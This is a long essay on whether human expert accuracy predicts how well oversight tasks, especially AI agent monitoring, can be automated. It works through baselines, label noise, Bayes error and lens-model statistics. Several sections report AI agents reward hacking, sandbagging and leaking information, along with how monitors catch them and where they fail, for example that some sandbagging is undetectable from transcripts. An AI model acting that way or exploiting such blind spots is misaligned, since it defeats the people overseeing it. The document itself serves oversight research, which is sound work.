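# Using human expert accuracy to predict whether an oversight task can be automated

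## What is being predicted, and how accuracy is measured

An oversight task is the job of judging, detecting or verifying something about another agent's work or conduct. People have long done this for one another's work as referees, auditors and examiners. Companies that run AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own) now need to oversee those agents too, and they give much of this work to other AI models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate model, the monitor, reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags anything suspicious for human reviewers to check. Those reviewers see less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

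People who plan to automate an oversight task want to know in advance how accurately a model will do it. The most readily available evidence is often the accuracy of human experts. A trained model looks likely to do well on a task where experts catch nearly every error, and likely to fail where they do little better than chance. How far to trust that inference depends on the task and on how expert accuracy was measured. A score of 65%, for example, means little unless we know which experts were tested and who decided the correct answers.

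### Three examples

Oversight tasks vary widely. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), good monitoring of an AI system can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Three cases show how much the tasks differ.

One task is judging whether a research paper's methods and claims are sound. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and an adjudication panel ruled on whether their complaints were justified. Some complaints concern a wrong equation, but others concern a weak comparison or an overstated conclusion, which competent readers may disagree about.

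Another oversight task is detecting cheating in an agent's log, the record of what the agent wrote and which commands it ran. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 such logs. In one log, the agent had to make a model-training script run faster. It skipped the training and linked to the reference model as though that were its own result. METR calls this reward hacking, which means getting the score by a route the task-setter did not intend. A reviewer who reads far enough into the log and understands the command can see the evidence.

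Of the three, verifying a proof has the clearest right answer, because each step either follows or does not. If the proof is in a formal language, a small program can check it line by line without relying on anyone's judgment. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs a reader to fill the gaps, and that reader can miss a false step.

### Match, exceed, delegate

A forecast about any of these tasks may address three questions, which people often confuse: whether a machine will match the experts, whether it will exceed them, and whether it will be good enough for delegation, which means letting its verdict stand without a person checking each case.

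Two judges with the same accuracy may make very different errors. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared people and image classifiers on the same 4,800 pictures, distorted with varying amounts of visual noise. Even where their overall accuracy was about equal, the people and the classifiers failed on different pictures. On some pictures, at least four of five classifiers were right but at most one of six people was. On others, the people were all correct and confident, and nearly all the classifiers were wrong. A company that replaces one with the other at equal accuracy will have the same error rate but different errors, which its other safeguards may not catch.

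Whether a machine is more accurate than people is harder to establish, because the usual evidence is its agreement with people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that agreement scores can show that a model matches human annotators but not that it does better. Their test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person's labels or the model's are closer to those of the remaining annotators. If the model does better by a statistically significant margin against at least half of the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost, they consider the replacement justified. The test needs only three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. It still measures closeness to the group, however, so a model scores worse for being right where the group is wrong.

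Whether to delegate a review task to a machine depends on factors that the accuracy comparison doesn't cover, such as how much harm a missed problem would cause and what would happen to the case if the machine didn't review it. A machine could be right 65% of the time where experts are right 55% of the time, and still be unfit to decide anything alone. A machine much less accurate than a careful expert could be worth using on logs that no expert would ever open. Pistillo and colleagues treat delegating review as a separate step from delegating the work itself and delegating decisions about it, and a company can take one step without the others.

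### Which humans

The human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same cases the machine sees. The score depends on which group is chosen. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform and counted an answer as right if any of a person's top three diagnoses matched the one the case's author intended. Medical students scored 55.8% and fully trained attending physicians scored 63.9%. Specialists scored 66.3% on cases in their own field, a smaller set of 166.

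The researchers then pooled the ranked lists of several people who had worked separately, giving more weight to the diagnoses each person had put first. Groups of nine scored 85.6% on the full set. On the specialists' own cases, lists pooled from two people outside the specialty scored 77.7%. A program that scored 75% on those cases would therefore score higher than the individual specialist but lower than a pair of outsiders, and it would be accurate to report either comparison.

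| People scored | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students, singly | Full set | 55.8% |
| Attending physicians, singly | Full set | 63.9% |
| Specialists in their own field, singly | Specialty cases | 66.3% |
| Two people outside the specialty, pooled | Specialty cases | 77.7% |
| Nine people, pooled | Full set | 85.6% |

The right human baseline depends on what it is used for. If a single reviewer does the job today, an automated system should beat that reviewer's score before replacing them. A panel's score is more informative about the cases themselves, because it shows how much a reader can learn from the material when individual mistakes cancel out.

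*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to compare AI systems with human cognition in general, recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This lay baseline is reasonable for general abilities, but for checking a proof in algebraic geometry it would be near chance and of no use to a forecaster.

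Published baselines often omit details readers need to interpret them. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. An expert given two minutes sets a different baseline from one given an afternoon. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should report the number of participants, the statistical uncertainty and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

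### Where the right answers come from

Ground truth is the answer that a study treats as correct when scoring. Sometimes it is an outside fact, such as a program crash, a tumour found by biopsy, or an error that the experimenters planted. Often it is only the judgement of other people who looked at the same material.

In ophthalmology, software is often tested against the judgments of human graders. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test software that reads eye images. The correct answers usually came from experienced graders looking at the same images the software received. One grader decided the answer in 17% of the datasets, two in 26%, and three or more in 25%; the rest did not specify. If the software detects something real that the graders missed, it is scored as an error. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among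 Non-Trained Retina Specialists* found that even specialists who treat diabetic eye disease daily grade images inconsistently. It concludes that comparing human and software graders fairly is difficult without an external standard.

A claim that a machine exceeds experts is strong when the correct answer is a fact that doesn't depend on expert judgment. When the correct answer is a panel's verdict, the claim means that the machine agrees with the panel more often than a lone expert does, which can be useful but does not show superhuman insight.

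Human labels also contain plain mistakes, or label noise. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the MALT logs. METR treats the other 8,229 as clean but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so a flawless monitor would appear to raise false alarms on about 6% of the unreviewed logs. METR scored its monitors only on the reviewed logs.

### The numbers

People most often quote accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. It is a poor measure for oversight because misconduct is usually rare. If one log in a hundred shows cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

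The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate avoid this problem. The first is the share of bad cases that the reviewer flags, and the second is the share of good cases that the reviewer flags. If a model gives every case a suspicion score, lowering the score needed for a flag catches more bad cases but also flags more good ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this tradeoff as the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On MALT, METR's best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the best monitors caught between 80% and 90% of the bad runs.

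Experts mostly give a yes or a no, so a study tends to have a full ROC curve for the machine and a single point for each person. The fair comparison is then to set the machine to the person's false-positive rate and see which of them detects more true cases.

Names for accuracy measures vary, so it helps to check how each one is defined. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* defines "false-positive rate" as the share of a reviewer's flags on clean papers that the panel judged clearly false. This rate can rise even when the reviewer makes fewer false flags. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given a more structured prompt, its false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

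For agreement between judges the common measure is kappa, which corrects for luck. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through an example with two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart tracings into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the tracings abnormal and the other 45%, so two people handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

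κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when positives are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 1% of logs at random will agree on 98% of logs, but their kappa will be zero.

Agreement also depends on how specific the question is. For *hacktrace* (2026), a dataset of coding agents that take shortcuts, an outside annotator labelled 305 logs without seeing the existing labels. The annotator's labels matched the existing ones 97% of the time on whether the agent had taken a shortcut (kappa 0.94), but only 78.5% of the time on which kind of shortcut it was.

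### Why good rates can still give bad flags

Suppose a company has 10,000 logs and 100 of them (1%) contain misconduct. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad logs and raises false alarms on 5% of the good ones. It therefore flags 90 bad logs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

The figure is low because the misconduct is rare. The monitor's rates are about the same as those of the best monitors on MALT. MALT's reviewed logs include 1,676 bad ones and 1,014 good ones, and at that mix the same two rates would make about 97% of flags correct. METR warns that the frequencies in its collection are a poor guide to how common such behaviour is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the general point that benchmarks fix the share of bad cases far above what deployed systems encounter, so any score that depends on that share carries over poorly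 to deployment. A human baseline from a test set in which half the cases are bad has the same problem.

Experiments show the effect too. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents under pressure to leak information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%, and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused. Only 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks.

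Whether 15% or 24% is tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag sends the log to a person, the company in the example reads 585 logs instead of 10,000 and still finds 90 of the 100 bad ones, which is worthwhile. If a flag halts the agent, the monitor stops 495 legitimate jobs. For half its flags to be right while it still catches 90% of the bad logs, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. The share flagged also depends on whether one counts calls or episodes. In the leak experiment, a threshold meant to flag 5% of single calls put at least one flag on 59% of episodes.

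### Five reasons an expert may score low

A human score of 60% can have at least five different causes, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. These causes lead to different forecasts for a machine.

The input may not contain the information needed for a correct judgment. METR thinks that some sandbagging cannot be detected from transcripts, because an agent that deliberately underperforms may leave a log like that of an honest failure. The best attainable accuracy, meaning the highest any rule could reach from those inputs, is then low, and a machine given the same log should fail as the expert does. Only better inputs can raise that limit. On MALT, access to the agents' written reasoning was key to catching sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which is visible in the code anyway.

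Experts may also do poorly when the cases contain a useful signal that nobody has learned to recognize, perhaps because experts in that field never find out which of their verdicts were wrong. Human accuracy is then almost useless for predicting whether the task can be automated. A model trained on enough cases with known outcomes may become far more accurate than any expert. But those outcomes have to come from a source other than the experts' judgment, because experts cannot supply labels for a pattern they do not see.

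Sometimes experts miss things because there is too much material to review. An engineer who would spot a bad command in a ten-line excerpt misses it on page 400 of a log. Pistillo and colleagues describe reviewers with so much agent output to check that they must either approve it unchecked or pass the review to more agents. A machine is likely to do well in such cases because it can read everything equally closely. The expert's score on short excerpts with ample time therefore predicts the machine's accuracy better than the expert's score on the full job.

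Human experts may misjudge a case because they lack the relevant knowledge. A good mathematician from the wrong field can accept a false lemma that a specialist would reject immediately. If the knowledge exists in writing, a model may well have learned it, so the model should be compared with the specialist. If nobody has the knowledge yet, which companies fear will happen as agents take over more of their research, there is no expert score to base a prediction on and nobody to label the training cases.

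Finally, experts may disagree about the standard. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five experienced obstetricians look at the same 20 tracings, and the number they call abnormal ranges from 6 to 12. Each obstetrician looks mediocre when scored against any one colleague, even if none of them overlooked anything. A machine can learn to predict the majority's verdict, possibly better than any single obstetrician does. But its score will still be less than perfect, and more training data will not improve it until people agree on what "abnormal" means.

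## What theory says a human score can and cannot show

A forecaster can use probability theory to work out what an expert's accuracy of 60% rules out, but not why the expert got that score. The argument starts from an exact definition of the best attainable accuracy.

Let x stand for everything the reviewer sees in one case, such as the full text of an agent's log. Let P(y|x) be the probability that y is the right answer among all cases with those same inputs. A perfect reviewer picks the most probable answer for each x. Averaged over all cases, the accuracy of that policy is

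A* = E[max over y of P(y|x)]

Suppose logs come in two equally common kinds. The agent cheated in 90% of the logs of one kind and in 40% of the other. The best rule flags every log of the first kind and passes every log of the second, so it is right for 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second, or 75% overall. More skill cannot raise that figure, because the remaining errors fall on logs that look the same whether or not the agent cheated.

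Statisticians usually work with the complement, 1 − A*, which they call the Bayes error. For yes-or-no questions, it equals the average of min(η, 1 − η), where η is the probability that the answer is yes given the inputs. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this formula to estimate the Bayes error from human judgments.

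### A floor without a ceiling

A person who sees only x cannot be more accurate than A*. Someone who gives the answer y with probability q(y|x) is right with probability

Σ q(y|x) P(y|x)

A person's accuracy is a weighted average of the probabilities of the possible answers. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a person's accuracy is a lower bound on the best attainable accuracy. If a referee finds 80% of planted errors without false alarms, the papers contain enough information to find at least 80%.

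The lower bound applies to a person's long-run accuracy, which a small test can overstate. On a test of 100 cases, a reviewer whose true accuracy is 60% will score 65% or better nearly one time in five. Using the top score among twenty experts on the same test overstates the lower bound further.

A human reviewer's accuracy does not set an upper limit on the best achievable accuracy. The reviewer may choose the less probable answer on any number of inputs, and the score does not show how many.

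How wide this leaves the range is easiest to see with two equally likely classes, good and bad. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far the inputs of bad cases differ from those of good ones. It is half the sum, over all possible inputs, of the absolute difference between P(x|bad) and P(x|good). It is 0 if the two kinds of case look exactly alike and 1 if no input ever occurs in both. The best rule assigns each x to the class in which it is more common, and adding up its successes gives

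A* = (1 + TV) / 2

If humans score 55%, the TV must be at least 0.1 but could be as high as 1, so the best attainable accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. If they score 95%, the TV must be at least 0.9, so the best attainable accuracy is between 95% and 100%. High scores are therefore more informative about the material than scores near chance, which are almost uninformative. For example, photographs of the retina carry a signal about the patient's sex that eye specialists had not learned to read.

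When bad cases are rare, accuracy gives a useless floor, since a reviewer who never flags anything scores close to 100%. Total variation (TV) still works because it also equals the largest gap between true-positive rate and false-positive rate that any rule could reach, however common the bad cases are. A reviewer who flags 40% of bad logs and 10% of good ones shows that TV is at least 0.3. A machine's results set a floor in the same way. The MALT monitors caught at least 80% of bad runs with a 5% false-positive rate, so TV is at least 0.75 for those logs.

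### When the expert knows more than the machine

The floor holds only if the person's verdict draws on nothing beyond x. Suppose an engineer reviews an agent's log after a colleague tells her that the same agent faked its results the day before. She might be right 80% of the time, even though the log alone allows at most 70% accuracy. Her score is a valid floor for a machine that receives both the log and the colleague's remark, but not for one that receives only the log.

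A comparison of accuracies cannot detect this kind of private information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show why with a small model. An outcome Y is the sum of two independent quantities and some noise:

Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm sees only X and predicts it exactly. The expert sees both X and U but uses only whether each is positive or negative, and she adds some noise. For natural choices of the distributions, the algorithm is much more accurate than the expert, but her judgments contain information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

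One test checks whether an expert used information beyond the recorded inputs. The analyst pairs past cases whose recorded inputs are the same or nearly the same. Within each pair, the analyst swaps the expert's two verdicts with probability one half, then recomputes how well the full set of verdicts fits the outcomes. The analyst repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled verdicts fit as well as the real ones. If the expert used only the recorded inputs, it should not matter which of two matching cases received which verdict. If shuffling nearly always makes the fit worse, the expert was telling apart cases that look identical in the data.

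Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and compared the doctors with a standard risk score computed from nine inputs. The score was arguably more accurate, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions reflected information missing from those inputs. The doctors' accuracy therefore did not guarantee that an algorithm restricted to the nine inputs could match them. Although this score did well, a forecaster who knew only the doctors' accuracy could not have counted on that.

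Exact matches are rare in rich material such as scans or long logs. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead uses groups of cases within which no model of a chosen type can usefully predict the outcome. If the expert's verdicts still track the outcome within such a group, the expert is adding something those models miss. In a chest X-ray task, people did not outperform the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The experts may have had information missing from the input, or they may have used a rule that models of that type cannot express. Only the missing information would invalidate the floor on A*, because a better model could express the rule.

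The practical remedy is to run the human baseline with exactly the inputs the planned monitor will get. If reviewers can also question the engineer, look up the agent's earlier runs or execute the code, their score measures performance on a different task.

### Why a machine may not reach what the inputs allow

Even when the expert and the machine get the same inputs, the expert's score sets a minimum only for A*, the highest accuracy any rule could reach with those inputs. A particular machine can score higher or lower than the expert, up to A*. If an expert scores 95%, a good rule exists, but a training procedure still has to find it.

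Automating an oversight task may fail because the model cannot represent the rule. A model that adds up points for each suspicious feature cannot learn that two commands are suspicious only when one appears without the other. A more flexible model can learn this rule but needs more examples, and with too few it fits chance patterns in the training data.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, put a number on the shortage of data. They study predictions of a quantity rather than a yes or no, and measure success by R², the share of the outcome's variation that the predictions account for. A model's error on new cases has two parts, irreducible noise and the model's failure to learn the true pattern. For a broad class of methods they derive a minimum size for the learning failure, which they call the limits-to-learning gap, L. It depends on the inputs and the fitting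 method but not on the outcome, so an analyst can compute it without knowing the true pattern. If a model achieves R² on new data, the R² of someone who knew the pattern must in large samples satisfy

R*² ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L)

If the measured R² is zero and L = 0.25, the attainable R² is at least 0.2. So an outcome may be fairly predictable even when a model appears to have learned nothing about it. The gap between measured and attainable R² is negligible when examples far outnumber the model's inputs, but it can become very large when inputs outnumber examples.

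For US stock market returns, the formula's bound implied that at least 20% of the variation was predictable in principle, even though the models' measured R² was negative, meaning that they predicted worse than a constant guess of zero. The best existing methods predict 1% to 2% of the variation in monthly returns. There is reason to doubt the 20% figure, because the derivation assumes that the noise is independent and equally large in every period, whereas real markets alternate between calm and turbulent spells. The result for Treasury bill rates is more convincing. The bound implied that 10% of the movement left over after a simple forecast was predictable, and a more flexible model then predicted that much of it.

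Labelled examples of agent misconduct are scarce and each log is long, which would severely limit the accuracy of a classifier trained from scratch. A language model already trained on code and prose from other sources needs far fewer examples, so the bound for the classifier has little bearing on the language model.

### Taking a judge's accuracy apart

An accuracy score alone does not show whether errors come from the judge or from the material being judged. Later researchers turned the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model into an equation that separates the two. The model treats a judgment and the true outcome as two quantities that both depend on the same visible cues. For example, a reviewer might rate how risky a code change is from its length, the number of files it touches and its author's record. The outcome could be the number of bugs that later appear.

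The analyst fits two linear formulas to the cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the reviewer's ratings. The correlation between ratings and outcome, called achievement, then splits up exactly:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

R_e is the correlation between the outcome and the formula that best predicts it, so it measures how well a linear rule can predict the outcome from these cues. R_s is the correlation between the reviewer's ratings and the formula that best imitates them. It measures consistency, since a reviewer who rates similar changes differently from day to day is hard to imitate. G is the correlation between the two formulas' outputs, and it is high when the reviewer weights the cues much as the formula for the outcome does. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive if the reviewer uses a relevant cue that the analyst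 left out, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum cannot capture.

A reviewer with G = 0.9, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0 on a task with R_e = 0.7 has an achievement of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50. The linear formula fitted to past outcomes achieves R_e, or 0.70, on the same cues. The reviewer weighs the cues nearly correctly but still scores well below the formula, partly because she is inconsistent.

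Another reviewer could reach 0.50 with perfect weights and perfect consistency on a task where R_e is only 0.5, and a linear model would do no better than she does. The same score therefore leads to opposite forecasts about automation for the two reviewers. In both cases, a nonlinear model might exceed R_e with the same cues, and any model might exceed it with more cues.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. In the earlier version the averages were:

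| Quantity | Mean |
|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.55 |
| Match between the judge's weights and the outcome's, G | 0.81 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.80 |
| Predictability from the cues, R_e | 0.79 |
| Unmodelled knowledge, C | 0.05 |

Across tasks, human accuracy correlated at only 0.40 with R_e, which measures how well a linear formula could do. Human accuracy therefore accounts for about 16% of the variation in the formula's accuracy (0.40 squared). Differences in human accuracy came mainly from how people used the cues, as measured by G, which correlated with human accuracy at 0.77.

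That figure probably understates the link in real work. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and many of these had only two or three cues and a level of predictability chosen by the experimenter. In the laboratory tasks, people were no more consistent when the task was predictable than when it was noisy. In the 48 field tasks, consistency rose with predictability (a correlation of 0.52), so people's scores should follow predictability more closely there than in the laboratory. However, G had no reliable relationship with predictability, even in the field tasks.

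Experts had a mean C of 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts used information or combinations of cues missing from the researchers' formulas. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for C and R_e, experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The lens equation implies that a formula fitted only to a reviewer's own ratings, with no data on outcomes, can outperform the reviewer. The formula applies her weights with perfect consistency, so R_s becomes 1 and its achievement is G × R_e, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The reviewer's own achievement was lower, at 0.50, because she applied her weights inconsistently.

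Judgment researchers call this bootstrapping, a term unrelated here to the statistical resampling method of the same name. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) sets out the conditions under which the model will predict better than the person it was built from, with diagnoses by clinical psychologists and physicians as the motivating case. The copying removes whatever the formula fails to explain, which can include knowledge as well as noise. If the reviewer in the example had C = 0.3 instead of zero, the second term of the equation would add 0.13 to her achievement, raising it to 0.63, the same as her model's.

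Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, went further and argued that even linear models with random weights outperform real judges. He chose the weights at random but coded every cue so that higher values went with higher outcomes. When cues overlap, different sets of positive weights tend to rank cases similarly, so the exact weights matter little. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discusses the simplest version, which weights every cue equally, and its use in deciding which bullet the Denver police should adopt. If these results hold for a task, the valuable part of expertise is knowing which cues to use and whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome.

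In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, models fitted to judges' own judgments had an average correlation of 0.64 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.55 for the judges. The models' advantage was larger for predictable tasks and inconsistent judges, and smaller for judges with more expertise. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the advantage from the lens statistics and did not test each model on new cases, where fitted formulas usually do somewhat worse.

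Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, restricted their review to tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. Models of the judges did better than the judges themselves in 42 of 52 tasks, but the average gain was only 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so their gain may be zero. Modeling weather forecasters produced no gain on four tasks of predicting temperature and precipitation. Six experienced polygraph examiners, who judged from charts whether people were lying about a theft, outperformed their models by 0.06. That task is closer to oversight than most in the collection, but the study is too small to show whether the examiners' advantage was real.

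Bootstrapping shows that a machine trained only on a person's verdicts can be more accurate than that person.

### Human labels as teacher

The same thing happens on a larger scale when many people label the training data for a classifier. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

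10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

A classifier can benefit from this averaging even if each case has only one label, because it pools many similar cases. Suppose a fraction ν of yes-or-no labels are wrong, with ν below one half and the errors falling at random. If the true probability of a yes is η, the share of yes labels among cases with those inputs will be

ν + (1 − 2ν) η

This exceeds one half exactly when η does. For each input, the most common label is still the best guess, so with enough data a model trained on labels that are 70% correct can approach the best attainable accuracy. Random errors make learning slower and more expensive but don't lower that limit.

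Majority voting does not correct errors that raters share. Suppose some form of cheating looks so much like normal work that each rater misses it 80% of the time. A majority of five will miss it 94% of the time, and adding more raters would make the labels on those cases even worse. A classifier trained on these labels learns that this form of cheating is acceptable, and more data makes it learn this more reliably. Weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor's labels, has the same problem.

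The average accuracy of the labellers is a poor guide to the accuracy of a model trained on their labels. A forecaster needs to know whether the labellers make the same mistakes. Measuring how often they agree is not enough, because people agree both when they are right and when the same thing has misled them. The forecaster also needs at least some cases where the correct answer is known independently.

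### Human labels as test

Faulty labels distort the measurement of a good model as well. Take a yes-or-no task on which a model is right 95% of the time and the test labels are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The model's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The model scores 86%, which is lower than both its true accuracy and the accuracy of the labels. A perfect model would score 90%. A model that copied every one of the labellers' errors would score 100% despite being right only 90% of the time, so this test would rank it above more accurate models.

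If the label accuracy q is known and the errors are independent, the analyst can correct for the distortion. The true accuracy is (score − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1), which here gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. The correction does not work when the model and the labellers tend to fail on the same cases, which is likely if the model learned from people similar to the labellers.

The same arithmetic shows that, contrary to a common belief, agreement between people is not a ceiling on a model's score. If errors are independent, two people who are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases, while the 95% model agrees with either of them on 86%. Inoshita (2026) makes this point in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, citing simulations by Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022).

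### Attempts to estimate the ceiling

Since a human score gives only a floor for A*, several researchers have tried to estimate A* itself. A popular approach is to ask many people about each case and use the split in their answers as the probability η. If 30 of 50 people say yes, η is about 0.6, and the best possible error on that case is about 0.4. Averaging these errors over cases gives the Bayes error. The calculation uses only the answers, which helps when the cases are confidential.

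A minimum error estimated from human labels can be wrong. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs, and CIFAR-10H adds about 50 human labels for each of its 10,000 test images. When the task was simplified to deciding whether the picture shows an animal, the human labels implied a minimum error larger than the 0.05% that an image classifier had achieved. Ushio and colleagues attribute the contradiction to image size. The original labels effectively came from full-size images, while the later raters saw only shrunken versions, which made them less sure.

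Ushio and colleagues correct the estimate using one reliable label per case. They sort the cases by the share of people who said yes, then fit a curve as closely as possible to the reliable labels without letting it fall as that share rises. The curve converts each share into an estimate of how often the reliable label is yes. This works even if people are too timid or too bold, as long as they rank the cases in the right order.

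A rater's probabilities can be well calibrated and still give the wrong estimate of the minimum possible error. Suppose good and bad cases are equally common and perfectly distinguishable. A rater who gives every case a 50% chance of being bad is well calibrated, because half the cases are bad. Those ratings imply a minimum error of 50%, but the true minimum is zero.

That example shows the main weakness of estimating an accuracy ceiling from human opinion. The method relies on people's uncertainty matching the real difficulty of each case. When the data contain a signal that nobody notices, people are unsure about cases a machine could settle, and the estimated ceiling is far too low. The method works best where experts already notice most of the useful information in the data.

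Ushio and colleagues also assembled 32,829 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to study the limits of peer review. They used the reviewers' average scores as the uncertain labels and the final decision as the reliable one. This choice is debatable because the people who make the final decision have read the reviews. The resulting estimate can show how well scores predict acceptance, but not how well any reader could recognise sound research.

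Small panels bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If 70% of all possible raters would say yes to a case, a panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time, making the case look certain. The estimated minimum error then averages 21%, although the true figure is 30%. The problem is minor with 50 labels per picture, but few datasets have that many.

Inoshita's study, from August 2026, examined how much such choices matter. The main dataset, GoEmotions, consists of short texts that about 3.4 people each had labelled for emotion. One tool is Fano's inequality, which converts uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If K labels are possible and H bits of uncertainty about the label remain after reading the text, the error rate e of any predictor must satisfy

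H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. With seven labels and 1.5 bits of uncertainty, e must be at least 26%. If the full distribution of labels is known, one minus the probability of the most common label gives the exact minimum, which is never lower than Fano's. Inoshita therefore relies mainly on the exact formula. The hard part is estimating the distribution from three or four opinions.

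For a seven-label version of the task, two standard estimators put the minimum error at 25.8% and 39.1%. A representative classifier's error was 38.8%, which leaves 13 points of possible improvement under the first estimate but is already below the minimum under the second. Across estimators and ways of removing careless labels, the share of the classifier's error that seemed irreducible ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. A share above 1 is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign that the estimate or the protocol is faulty. The only claim that held in all the checks was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

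The 33% is specific to how the study defines the right answer, which is the label that a randomly chosen annotator would give. The irreducible part is therefore the unpredictability of annotators. If an oversight task has an external answer, such as whether an agent deleted a file, disagreement among reviewers would not directly determine the limit.

### Whether such limits can be known

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) argue that nobody can know how predictable an outcome ultimately is. They divide prediction error into four parts: a model's failure to find the true relationship, badly measured outcomes, missing or badly measured inputs, and true randomness. Research can reduce the first three, but nobody can know when only randomness remains. An outcome that looks unpredictable from today's data may become easy to predict once someone records the right information.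 Yan and Rahal write about predicting human lives, where forecasts from conventional surveys did poorly, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, but administrative records and children's essays have since given better results.

The objection defeats any claim that an outcome is unpredictable in itself. It is weaker against A*, which is defined for a fixed set of inputs. A company that plans to give a monitor only the agent's commands wants to know what can be inferred from those commands, and that question has a definite answer, even if it is hard to find. Adding the agent's written reasoning changes x and therefore A*. The monitor's designers can choose to add it, whereas a sociologist cannot easily get a better record of someone's childhood.

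Yan and Rahal are still right that evidence for a low ceiling is much harder to get than evidence for a high floor. If any person or machine succeeds once on a large enough test with the same inputs, that permanently establishes a floor. However many methods fail, the next one may do better. The most direct evidence for a ceiling is a set of cases with identical inputs but different right answers, such as identical logs from sandbagging and from an honest failure. Any rule must give both cases the same answer, so it will get one wrong. Experimenters who plant the misconduct themselves can look for such pairs because they know the right answer without relying on a reviewer.

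## Studies that compare human and machine scores across many tasks

Human and machine accuracy can mathematically be far apart on any one task, but they may still tend to rise and fall together across tasks. Testing this requires a human score and a machine score on each of many tasks. Few researchers have collected such scores, and the results disagree. A large meta-analysis of exam scoring found no relationship, while smaller studies of other work found correlations between 0.5 and 0.6.

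### Scoring ten exam questions

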